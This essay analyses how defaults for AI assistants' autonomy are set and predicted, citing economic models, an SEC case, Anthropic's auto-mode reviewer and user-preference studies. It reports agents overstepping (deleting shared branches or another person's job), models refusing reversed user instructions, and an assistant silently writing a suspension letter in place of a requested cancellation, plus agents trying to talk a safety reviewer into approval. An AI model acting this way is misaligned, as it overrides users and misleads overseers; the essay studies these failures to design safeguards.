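Training is one possible source, because developers train agents to complete tasks, and a model may learn to continue where a person would have stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. An agent told to "clean up old branches" of a code project tried to delete the copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent understands the goal and is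 trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. A model with this tendency might also treat a vague remark as consent to a lasting arrangement. The log collects only cases that went wrong, so we can't tell from it how common they are.

Revenue can also distort a default, in either direction. Providers often charge by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, so they earn more when an agent does more. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it would worry him if an engineer on a $500,000 salary used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Nvidia's sales depend on that use. A flat subscription changes the incentive, because each extra task uses the provider's computing power and brings in no direct revenue. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026), an economic model of how companies design AI products, finds that a provider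 may even profit from limiting what its cheaper products do, because otherwise the customers who most want to delegate might not pay for the expensive ones.

The third source is the way a company measures success. If it counts the tasks its assistant finishes, a meeting confirmation that the assistant sends counts as a success, but one that the user writes herself isn't counted, and neither is whatever she valued about writing it. A predictor tuned to this measure would recommend delegating more, even if nobody at the company had asked for that.

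### Who actually decides

The user can change the setting, but having the right to decide doesn't guarantee control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and control over what happens real authority. A manager with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and their aims don't clash too badly, she does better to approve what he proposes, and he then has the real authority.

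In their model, the manager learns enough to judge the options for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the best project, worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, she accepts his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α*, which is at most 1, measures how well his favourite project serves her. Leaving aside the effort of becoming informed, she can expect

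*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose that *B* is 100, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.6. A manager who is informed half the time expects 77, and her subordinate's proposal determines the outcome in 45% of cases. If she has the same formal authority but is so busy that she is informed only a tenth of the time, she expects about 59, and his proposal determines the outcome in 81% of cases.

A user who never opens the settings is in a similar position. She has formal authority over the default, but whoever predicts it has the real authority. She could regain some control by studying the settings, but that would take the attention that delegating was supposed to save. A separate predictor whose aims are closer to hers would instead raise *α*, which is the economic argument for having one.

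Aghion and Tirole also found an advantage in giving up formal authority, which is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to gather information and show initiative. This advantage probably matters less for AI systems. Their effort on a task depends on their training and computing budget and, as far as anyone knows, not on whether a user might overrule them.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) examines when a person should hand a decision to a better-informed agent instead of asking for its advice. Dessein found that handing it over is better as long as the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to the person's uncertainty. By this test, a new user who doesn't know which emails an assistant handles well has more reason to accept its settings than an experienced user with the same conflict of interest.

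Dessein found that it is sometimes best to give control to an intermediary. The 2000 working-paper version of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* explains that intermediaries can limit the loss of control while preserving enough communication. A separate predictor could fill this role if its interests were closer to the user's than the delegate's are. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme, which weakens the case for permission prompts. But this result is about how good the decisions are, and people may also value a veto for its own sake, as the students in *Assistant or Actor?* seemed to.

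### A model of the disagreement

In Caro-Burnett's model, an AI and its user can disagree even when both care about good work. A user who keeps a task gets a payoff of 1. If she delegates it, she gets *x* minus the AI's expected error, where *x* is her readiness to delegate, meaning what flawless help would be worth to her. The expected error is 1/(*kIθ*), where *θ* is the AI's reliability on this particular task, *k* is the general precision of the technology, and *I* is the richness of the interface, including tools such as templates, logs and approval controls. The AI observes *θ*, but the user doesn't, and even the provider can't fully assess it.

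If the user knew *θ*, she would delegate whenever doing so gave her at least as much as keeping the task:

*x* − 1/(*kIθ*) ≥ 1, or equivalently *θ* ≥ 1/(*kI*(*x* − 1)).

The AI's payoff also rises with the quality of the work, but it leaves out the 1 that she gives up. The AI gets nothing if it declines, so it offers to act whenever

*x* − 1/(*kIθ*) ≥ 0, or equivalently *θ* ≥ 1/(*kIx*).

Because *x* − 1 is smaller than *x*, the user's cutoff is always higher than the AI's. Between the two cutoffs, the AI offers to do work that the user would rather keep. The AI loses nothing by claiming to be reliable, so she learns only whether it offers. She must then accept or refuse based on the average quality of the work it offers to do.

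In one example, a user has *x* = 2, *k* and *I* are both 1, and reliability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 4. The AI's cutoff is 1/2 and the user's is 1.

| Reliability | Expected error | Her payoff if she delegates | Does the AI offer? | Would she accept if she knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Yes | No |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes, just |
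| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.75 | Yes | Yes |

The AI always offers to do the task, and an eager user always accepts, because delegating gains her about 0.41 on average over keeping the task. Reliability is below 1 for half a unit of a range 3.5 units wide, so she would refuse one delegation in seven if she could see how reliable the AI was. Refusing those would raise her average gain to about 0.46. The conflict therefore reduces an eager user's possible benefit by only about an eighth.

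Caro-Burnett doesn't discuss defaults that an AI sets about its own role, so applying the model to them extends it. In the model, the user decides whether to accept each offer. Under a self-set default, the AI's offer takes effect unless she intervenes, which matters most to a user who gains little from delegating. With *x* at 1.2 and everything else unchanged, her cutoff is 5, above the highest reliability the AI can have, so she never wants it to act. The AI's cutoff is about 0.83, so it would be willing to act in about 90% of cases. In Caro-Burnett's model, she refuses and loses nothing. If the AI's willingness set the default and she didn't change it, she would lose about 0.27 per task on average.

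Better technology helps the eager user more than the reluctant one. If *k* doubles, which halves every error, the eager user's cutoff falls to 0.5 and she no longer disagrees with the AI. The reluctant user's cutoff falls to 2.5. She would want the AI to act in only 43% of cases, but it would now act in all of them.

The model also leaves out some of the most reluctant people, because it assumes that *x* is above 1, which means everyone would prefer flawless help to doing the task themselves. That is reasonable for expense reports, but a person who wants to write her own letter of condolence doesn't want even a flawless substitute. For such tasks, no level of reliability would bring the two sides into agreement.

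### Advisers who prescribe what they sell

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar conflict. A robo-adviser is a program that chooses and manages investments for customers. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged three subsidiaries of the broker Charles Schwab over a robo-adviser they advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the program kept part of each portfolio in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers.

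Schwab told customers that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions holding the cash would make them less money for the same risk. An SEC official said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

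The case closely resembles a self-set default, because customers accepted a setting that software had chosen, apparently for their benefit, while the company earned money from it. The misleading disclosures ran from March 2015 to November 2018, and a customer looking only at her own account would have had trouble telling whether the allocation was chosen for caution or for Schwab's profit. But the SEC faulted Schwab for misleading people about the cash, not for having a financial interest in it. The case therefore shows that such conflicts can affect an automated recommendation, but not that honest disclosure would have been inadequate.

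A year later the SEC proposed to go beyond disclosure. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required brokers and investment advisers to "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" certain conflicts in technology that predicts or guides what investors do. In one of its examples, a broker who earns a commission on each trade has a reason to encourage frequent trading. Similarly, a company that charges by the token has a reason to encourage frequent delegation. In another of the SEC's examples, firms that sell their own products have a reason to favour them. The SEC also warned that software could put a firm's interests first without the firm intending it, and could quickly spread the harm to many people.

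Under the SEC's proposal, a conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into account, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* explained that firms would then have to identify any conflicts that put their interests ahead of investors' and remove them or neutralize their effects. An AI company could apply the same test to a predictor by asking first whether it maximizes revenue or usage, even in part, and then whether that changes the settings people receive.

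The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with a batch of others, in a notice of the same title. It said that any future action would require a new proposal. The rule would have covered brokers and investment advisers, not email assistants.

### What has to be separate

If software picks the default, it isn't obvious who the choice architect is. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) argues that any choice architect, human or machine, selects the design most likely to achieve an objective fixed in advance from a set of options. A machine can therefore be a choice architect, and its objective may not be the user's welfare.

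Mills and Sætra imagine a restaurant whose app shows each customer a different menu. A learning system arranges the menus to maximize long-term profit, and nobody at the company can explain why a customer sees a particular menu. They call this a "veil of complexity" and argue that it changes little about who is responsible. People still wrote the program, decided where to use it, told it what to maximize, chose what it could vary, and shaped the data it learned from.

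Separating the predictor from the delegate therefore requires giving them different objectives, because two models that are both told to maximize finished tasks will tend to favour the same settings. A company could also run a single model and correct its objective. Caro-Burnett suggests something like this for a hospital, which could reward an AI that reviews insurance claims for handing over those that a person would handle better. If the AI fully counted what the user gives up by delegating, it would apply the user's cutoff instead of its own. In the example above, it would then do a seventh less work, and the eager user would gain more.

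That remedy would be simpler than adding a second model, but the company would have to quantify how much each user values keeping a task, which is what the predictor was supposed to find out. Users would also have to trust that the company had used an honest number. With separate systems, they could instead check which information and settings each system can reach, which is easier.

Mills and Sætra suggest that designers ask themselves whether they could predict and explain how a randomly chosen person will be nudged, and whether that person could meaningfully choose otherwise. When defaults are learned, designers may be unable to explain an individual setting. But they can say what they told the system to maximize, and users have little reason to trust a company that won't disclose this.

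### Ways to divide the authority

One way to divide authority is to put the predictor where the agent can't reach it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* proposes a permission assistant, which was right about 85% of the time in tests. The assistant runs in the agent's scaffolding, the ordinary software around a language model that fetches data, starts the model and connects it to the network. The agent's model has no direct access to the assistant, so it can't simply grant itself a permission. However, the design assumes that the agent and its scaffolding are trustworthy, though fallible. It doesn't specify who should own the predictor or what goal the owner should give it.

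Another way is to limit what the decision-maker reads. The AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is about to run. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the results its tools return, to keep the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision with a line such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

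In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls caught the most, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see her messages. Anthropic chose a reviewer that sees both the user's messages and the tool calls, but this design has gaps too. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. It also let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions.

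The reviewer treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It counts "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. When one agent hands work to another, the second receives the instruction as if the user had written it, so everything it does then looks authorized. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction when the first agent issues it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and consults the user.

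Anthropic writes the reviewer's fixed instructions for interpreting consent, and the user can edit lists of what to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. When auto mode starts, it drops broad standing permissions the user has granted, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the reviewer.

A predictor of delegation preferences could work under the same restriction. Its inputs would include what the user has said and what she has chosen to do herself, but not the delegate's estimate of how much she would appreciate its help.

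A ceiling, a limit on autonomy that no default can exceed, requires no prediction. Docker, a company that makes tools for packaging and running software, lets people run agents that others wrote. According to Docker's *Permissions*, an agent's author can suggest a starting mode, even one in which every action runs without asking the user, but any mode the user has chosen takes precedence. If the user forbids an action for all their agents, no author can permit it.

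But her protection depends on what she has set. If she has expressed no preference, she gets the author's mode. Even in the strictest mode, which otherwise prompts her about every action, a rule from the author allowing an action removes the prompt unless she has forbidden that action. Docker advises people to read the settings of agents they download or to fix a mode of their own. The people most likely to leave a predicted default alone are the least likely to do either.

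A limit on autonomy that starts low avoids this problem. Microsoft has one for an agent that investigates and repairs faults in services on Azure, its cloud platform. A global setting caps the autonomy of every task and starts at "Review", in which the agent proposes a change and waits for approval. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to "Autonomous". A person, rather than the agent, therefore makes the prediction from past behaviour.

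Aghion and Tirole mention that rules restricting what subordinates may do can bring their choices closer to a manager's wishes. A ceiling on what an AI may do works the same way, and it limits the damage from a biased predictor even if nobody detects the bias. But it doesn't correct bias below the limit. If a user's ceiling lets the assistant send routine replies, a predictor that favours delegation can still have the assistant send them when she would have preferred drafts.

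### What the delegate knows

The main objection to separation is that the delegate has the best information about its own reliability. A separate predictor may predict the user's wishes well but not whether the delegate can handle a given email. Caro-Burnett's model, extended to defaults as before, gives a rough measure of how much this matters. The table shows each user's average gain or loss per task compared with doing everything herself, assuming she keeps the default.

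| Who sets the default | Eager user (*x* = 2) | Reluctant user (*x* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate, by its own cutoff | +0.41 | −0.27 |
| A separate predictor that knows *x* but not reliability | +0.41 | 0 |
| A system that knows reliability and applies the user's cutoff | +0.46 | 0 |

Separation on its own does nothing for the eager user. The predictor can't identify the one in seven delegations that are bad, so it lets the AI act every time, just as the delegate would. Separation fully protects the reluctant user, because the predictor only needs to know how little she gains from delegating to conclude that the AI should hold back. With these numbers, the predictor starts to recommend delegation once *x* passes about 1.54. The case for separation is therefore strongest for people and tasks with little to gain from an AI's help, and weakest for routine work that most people are glad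 to hand over.

The best arrangement in the table needs both the delegate's knowledge and the user's priorities. The delegate could report how confident it is and leave the decision to the predictor, but it has a reason to exaggerate if its payoff ignores what the user gives up. The predictor would have to compare those reports with how the work turned out and discount them accordingly. Real models may also misjudge their own reliability, whereas Caro-Burnett assumes that the AI knows it exactly. If they do, a record of past results might be a better guide than the delegate's own estimate, which weakens the objection somewhat.

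Another objection is that the same company will usually supply both models. A separate predictor can keep the delegate's arguments out of the decision, and the company can give it a different objective, but the company still trained both models and earns the same revenue from delegation. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between formal and real authority to businesses that take advice from commercial AI. The vendor sets a model's basic leanings in training, and the business can adjust prompts and workflows but can't undo those leanings.

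Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each, then changed the circumstances to favour the other option. A version of Meta's Llama with alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model toward chosen values, was much less able to change its recommendation than the version without it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. So if a vendor's training made its models lean toward action, a customer might not be able to remove that leaning by writing better instructions for the predictor. The evidence is indirect, because Park studied business advice, not delegation, and didn't test whether two models from one vendor share the same leanings.

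A predictor from another company would not share revenue or training with the assistant. But the user would have to trust a second company to read her mail, and that company would have its own interests. If it sold a rival assistant, it might understate how much she wants to delegate to this one. If it got complaints about wrongly sent emails but never about needless questions, it would tend to make its predictor recommend asking too often. For the predictor to be neutral, the company would have to earn the same fee whatever the predictor recommended, and someone would have to hold the company responsible for both wrongly sent emails and needless questions.

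## How accurately people's delegation preferences can be predicted

Even a predictor that is separate from the delegate and earns nothing from its recommendations can be wrong about what a person wants. By the cost rule, an assistant should act unasked only if its confidence that she wants it to exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*, so the case for predicting depends on how often real predictors are right. Few researchers have measured this, and most of their results concern sharing data or buying things, which are only part of what people delegate.

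### Predicting permission decisions

The most detailed test is in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, in which people imagined training a personal assistant in 2049. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people and dropped two for invalid responses. Each participant answered 20 permission questions from a pool of 65 invented requests in eight areas, including travel, health and finance. For example, when the request was to retrieve last year's tax filing, participants decided whether a tax program could have their Social Security number. They could choose "always share", "never share", or one of two answers in between that told the assistant to ask next time.

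The language model bases its predictions on a person's past decisions and a description of her age range, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy. It also receives recommendations from collaborative filtering, which draws on people with similar records, but only when confidence in those recommendations is high.

| What the predictor could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The description, but none of her past decisions | 66.9% |
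| Her decisions on 1–4 earlier requests | 77.7% |
| Her decisions on 4–16 earlier requests | 85.1% |
| The same, counting only its most confident predictions | 94.4% |

Using a few of a person's past decisions improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Most requests involved several pieces of data, so even one request could reveal several decisions. Recommendations based on other people's choices improved the language model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, from 84.4% without them.

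The 94.4% figure applies to only 25.9% of the requests, so a system that required that level of confidence would still have to ask about the other three quarters.

For a new user with no history, the predictor was also slightly less accurate than a program that always predicted "allow" would have been. Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so that program would have been right 69.3% of the time. It would have missed every refusal, though, whereas the predictor identified about 69% of them. Even so, a description of a new user is a poor basis for deciding what an assistant may do unasked.

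### What the 85% leaves out

Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. When a task needed the data, participants chose "always" about 34% of the time and "never" about 11%. More than half the time, then, they told the assistant to ask again, and the 85% figure excludes those answers. The test measures how well the system can tell a firm yes from a firm no, but not whether it can tell when a person wants to be asked, which an AI has to judge when it sets a default about its own role.

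Precision matters more than accuracy when deciding whether an AI system should act without asking. In this study, a "positive" prediction means that the person would grant permission. The predictor's precision was 92.8%, so people had refused about 7 in 100 of the permissions it would have granted. Acting without asking is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong disclosure is less than 1/(1 − 0.928), or about 14, times as bad for the person as answering a prompt. If answering a prompt takes ten seconds, the disclosure must be less bad than losing two and a half minutes. Sending a film preference to the wrong app might meet that test, but sending a passport number would not. Without any history, precision falls to 83% and the limit to about six prompts.

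Accuracy also varied widely between people. The predictor was right every time for 12.7% of them, but it averaged only 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. One participant shared freely in travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused in finance, shopping and social ones. The predictor was right about her 49% of the time, apparently because it carried over patterns from one group of tasks to the other. If the assistant used the average confidence level for her, it would act in many cases where it should have asked.

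Accuracy also varied with the kind of data. It was 100% for fitness goals, 71% for driver's licence numbers and 59% for payment details. The system did best where people agreed, and they agreed most about data that few of them minded sharing. Most of its mistakes about payment details were under-delegation errors, in which it refused permissions that people would have granted. These errors are usually less harmful than over-delegation errors, but they mean that the system saved people the least effort on the decisions that were hardest to predict.

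Two later projects reused the same answers but included the people who wanted to be asked. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, tried to distinguish "always share" from the other three answers using people's traits but not their past decisions. Given one "always" answer and one other answer, their model gave the "always" answer the higher probability about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *PrivacySIM* tested nine language models on 1,000 people from five privacy studies, including the one that collected these answers. Each model was given some combination of a person's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes, but not the person's earlier decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, most of which were on four- or five-point scales. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost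 no difference.

Two other findings from *PrivacySIM* matter for setting defaults with a questionnaire. People's stated privacy concerns were often not the best predictor of their choices, and the people with the most experience of AI, who are probably the most likely to use agents, were the hardest to predict.

### Predictions that copy mistakes

The participants' own choices were often poor by the researchers' standard. In five of the 20 questions, the assistant asked for both necessary and unnecessary data. In some questions, participants said which data they thought the task needed before they decided on permissions. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't.

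Sharing too much was much more common than sharing too little. Participants shared the name of their online workspace with the assistant in 89% of the cases where it wasn't needed, perhaps because they weren't sure what it was for. They were more careful with sensitive data and withheld their Social Security number in 46% of cases, sometimes when the task required it.

Testing a predictor on more choices of the same kind won't show that it has learned these mistakes, because each mistake it reproduces counts as a correct prediction. The researchers' standard also has limits, because a person may reasonably share data a task doesn't need if she doesn't mind who has it. But when people wrongly believed that data was necessary, 30% of their answers were "always share", and each of those would become a standing permission based on a misunderstanding.

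People also became more cautious after the assistant asked for something it didn't need. The share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%. A record of their earlier choices wouldn't show that change.

### When "ask me first" is an answer

A smaller study looks more directly at when an assistant should act. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) showed 15 people invented shopping and hotel-booking cases and asked how far an AI agent could go without checking with them, with the options "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". The cases varied in how well the item suited the shopper, how much was known about it, its price, whether the shopper could return it, and whether stock was running out.

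In 37 of 63 answers, shoppers ruled out an automatic purchase even when the product suited them, had a normal price and could be returned. People also disagreed about which purchases should be automatic. A model trained on one person's answers predicted between 55% and 93% of that person's remaining answers correctly, depending on the person, while a model trained on everyone else's answers predicted between 30% and 68%. With 30 to 40 of a person's own answers, a model could predict whether they would allow an automatic purchase with a median accuracy of 79%.

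That accuracy is less useful than it sounds. People allowed automatic purchases in only a quarter of the clothing cases, so a system that never bought anything unasked would have been right in 75% of them. The best models had a precision of 63–65%, so more than a third of the purchases they would have made were ones the person had not allowed. By the cost rule, buying unasked would be worthwhile only if a wrong purchase were less than about three times as bad as a prompt. A stricter threshold could raise the precision, but the agent would then ask more often.

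One member of Shimizu and colleagues' research team judged all 270 cases, so they could test whether a preference learned in one area carries over to another. A model trained and tested on the same area, either clothing or hotels, predicted that person's answers correctly 83–91% of the time. When they trained it on one area and tested it on the other, it was right 31–32% of the time, about as often as a random guess among three options. The result comes from only one person, but it suggests that an assistant can't infer how a user wants it to handle her email from how she lets it handle her shopping.

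Other people's choices were much less helpful for prediction in the shopping study than in the data permissions study, where collaborative filtering alone was right 83% of the time. People may agree more about which app should see which data than about how much checking they want. Dropping the "ask next time" answers probably also made participants in the permissions study look more alike. But the shopping study had only 15 people, each playing a shopper described to them, and a larger group might have included closer matches for each person.

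### Predicting from the task

A company could avoid collecting personal histories by predicting preferences from the task instead. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) tested this for cars. They asked 126 people, nearly all in Germany, how much they would want a car's assistant to do for 14 functions, on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 0 the person does the task without help, at level 1 the person does it with only suggestions from the assistant, at level 2 the assistant needs approval, at level 3 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it, and at level 4 it does the task alone. Average preferences ranged from 0.53 for starting a film to 2.77 for giving a weather update, with sending a text message at 1.15.

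Participants also rated each function on 12 characteristics, such as safety risk, urgency and the risk of social embarrassment. The best model for predicting the preferred level from these ratings had an F1 score of 0.42. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right cases and adds fewer wrong ones. A rule that always named all five levels scored 0.37, and a model given the function but none of the ratings scored 0.43.

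The ratings were more useful for comparing functions. When Zepf and colleagues left one function out of the training data and predicted it from the other 13, the predicted averages put the functions in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.73 depending on the model. A designer could therefore use task characteristics to decide which functions should start with more autonomy, even though the same model couldn't predict what a particular driver wanted.

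This is because about 20% of the variation in preferences was between functions and another 20% was between people, some of whom wanted more automation in general. The remaining 60% came from individual people's views about individual functions, mixed with noise. A good default for each function can capture only the differences between functions, and a score for how much someone likes to delegate in general can add the differences between people. To predict more, a system needs to know what a particular person wants for a particular function, and nobody knows how much of that 60% is a stable preference that it could learn.

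This gives some support to personalization, because no uniform default can account for most of the variation. But if much of the 60% is noise, even a personalized system with years of a user's history would often be wrong.

### Learning by watching

*Deep Personalization* tested Coco, a prototype desktop assistant, with ten people for a week. Coco watches a person's screen as they work, which lets it collect evidence that a survey can't. A thumbs-up counted as a good suggestion, a thumbs-down or a dismissal as an unwanted one, and a direct request for help while Coco was silent as a missed opportunity. By these measures, Coco's average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of the ten people received no suggestions they found helpful.

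One of the researchers also examined the rules that Coco had learned from a week of the researcher's own work. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it had learned to offer help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but stay quiet when the user was only scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had learned that the user welcomed help writing missing text but preferred to personally insert material they had already checked. Few people would think to put such detailed preferences about who does what in a settings menu.

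Behaviour also seemed to be a better guide to users' preferences than a written description. In a simulated test with four invented users, models given an exact description of the user's preferences scored between 0.27 and 0.39, while models that adapted to feedback scored between 0.35 and 0.48. A language model played the users, so this result is better evidence of how well models apply a description than of how real people behave.

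Coco predicts when to offer help, and mistakes about that do less harm than mistakes about when to act unasked. A user can dismiss an unwanted offer with a click, whereas an email she didn't want sent can lose her a client. Coco's score also probably overstates its accuracy, because when it fails to offer help that people want, they don't always ask for it, and those misses aren't counted. Some of the improvement may have come from people learning what the assistant could do, since there was no comparison group.

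If Coco learned only from rejected suggestions, it might stop making any. To prevent this, it looks back for moments when the user repeated an operation, got stuck or turned to an AI, and treats its earlier silence as a mistake. But a user may repeat an operation because she wants to do it herself. The researchers acknowledge that these moments are only possible opportunities to help and don't confirm what the user prefers, so they rely on her later reactions to correct errors.

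*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a browser agent that stops to ask the user only when it predicts that she would want to step in. In a preliminary study, people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version that worked the same way but didn't predict when they would intervene. This is evidence that people like well-timed questions, but the ratings don't measure how often the agent went ahead when it should have stopped.

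### When history overrides a new instruction

A prediction based on someone's history can be accurate for months and then fail when she changes her mind. A personalized default should give way as soon as she says what she wants. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Yang describes "relational schema lock-in", in which the assistant's accumulated picture of a user overrides her current instruction without her permission.

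Yang first collected 118 public reports of AI systems that seemed to hold users to their past behaviour. In one report, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Such reports can't show how common this is, because people post about the cases that annoy them.

The next study tested six models under controlled conditions. Each model spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive about removing a senior employee called Alex. The executive then reversed course, for example by defending the removal and then asking for an email offering Alex the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested document in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in all 45. When Yang retested five of the models without the earlier conversation, they complied with all 130 requests, so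 that conversation caused the resistance.

Models that complied delivered 197 documents, and 71 of them contained changes the user hadn't requested, mostly added apologies or softer wording. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email announcing that decision. Another 36 included an email announcing a pause or delay instead, and the rest did not include the email.

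Yang then measured the effect on people. In a hypothetical scenario, 360 participants invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. After the lead investor withdrew $6,000, every participant chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Each participant received one of six scripted replies from the assistant.

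| How the assistant responded | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Finally said they wanted to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 65% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 57% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its opinion first | 61% | 0% | 57% |
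| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 12% | 75% | 70% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent a letter that kept the investment pending, although they had asked for one that ended it. Nothing in the chat pointed out the change. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to suspend the investment, and the other 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. People in this group didn't think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than people whose assistant had simply complied did. Yang asked people what they wanted only after they had sent the letter, so it isn't clear how many had noticed that it differed from their request, or whether reading it had changed their minds.

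In the first row, where the assistant did exactly what people asked, 26 of 60 still ended up preferring suspension. Their earlier support for the startup therefore carried some information about what they would want later, and an assistant that suspected they might reconsider would often have been right. That could justify asking them before an irreversible step, but not changing the letter without telling them, since more than half of this group still wanted to cancel.

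The experiment used one fictional investment and a scripted assistant, so it doesn't show how often real assistants do this or how people would act with their own money. It also concerned the content of a decision rather than who makes it, which is what a delegation default sets. But a delegation default could fail in the same way. An assistant that has learned that its user never writes her own replies to meeting requests might answer a client's request just after she has said she wants to handle that client herself.

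Narrower memories can fail in a similar way. Yan cites a permission assistant called Janus, which turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case sometimes did not suit a later one.

### Tests that would settle it

None of these studies compared a prediction about delegation with what the same person later thought of a real action. A direct test would run a predictor alongside a working email assistant for a few months. The assistant would keep asking the user, and before each answer the predictor would record whether it would have acted, asked or held back. Some weeks later, the researchers would show each user a sample of these cases, including what happened afterwards, and ask which of the three responses they would have wanted. Using earlier months to predict preferences in later ones would also show how quickly a user's history goes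 out of date, which a test on answers from a single 18-minute session can't do.

Researchers should put some cases to each person twice, because a person's consistency limits how well any predictor can score. Suppose someone answering two-option questions gives their considered answer 90% of the time and slips the other 10%. Their two sets of answers would agree only 82% of the time, and a predictor that knew their considered wishes perfectly would score 90% against either set. So 85% accuracy could be close to the best possible for one person and poor for another. Shimizu and colleagues left such a repeat test to future work, so they can't fully separate lasting differences between people from unclear cases and inconsistent answers.

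Some delegation choices may not be predictable. *Vision* (2026) points out that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may decide based on something the assistant can't observe. It suggests that the assistant could then choose whichever action is easier to reverse, or ask only if the consequences are substantial. Repeating the same question later would help identify these cases, because the user's answers would change even though the situation had not.

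Even with a well-designed test, it would be hard to show that a predictor is accurate enough for serious actions. If a mistake is as bad as 100 prompts, the predictor must be right more than 99% of the time when it acts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 correct predictions in a row. Someone who confirms several meetings a day might supply that many in a few months, but hardly anyone signs 300 contracts. For rare and serious actions, researchers would have to pool results from many people, and the pooled figure could hide someone like the participant whose preferences Wu's system predicted correctly only half the time.

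## Whether an approval shows what a person wants

Every permission prompt leaves a record of what the agent proposed and how the user answered. A company that wants to predict delegation preferences without running surveys will probably start with these records, since a busy user can answer dozens of prompts a day. A predictor trained on them treats each approval as evidence that the user wanted the action, and a long run of approvals as evidence that the agent can stop asking.

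All three positions depend on what approvals mean. People who favor predicting users' preferences need approvals to reveal those preferences, because few users will fill in a questionnaire. Asking users instead works only if they read the prompts, because a prompt doesn't protect someone who approves everything. Separating the predictor from the delegate doesn't avoid the problem, since the predictor would still learn from users' answers to the delegate's requests.

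### Almost every prompt gets a yes

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a similar approval rate for Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. In one week of interactive command-line sessions, Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

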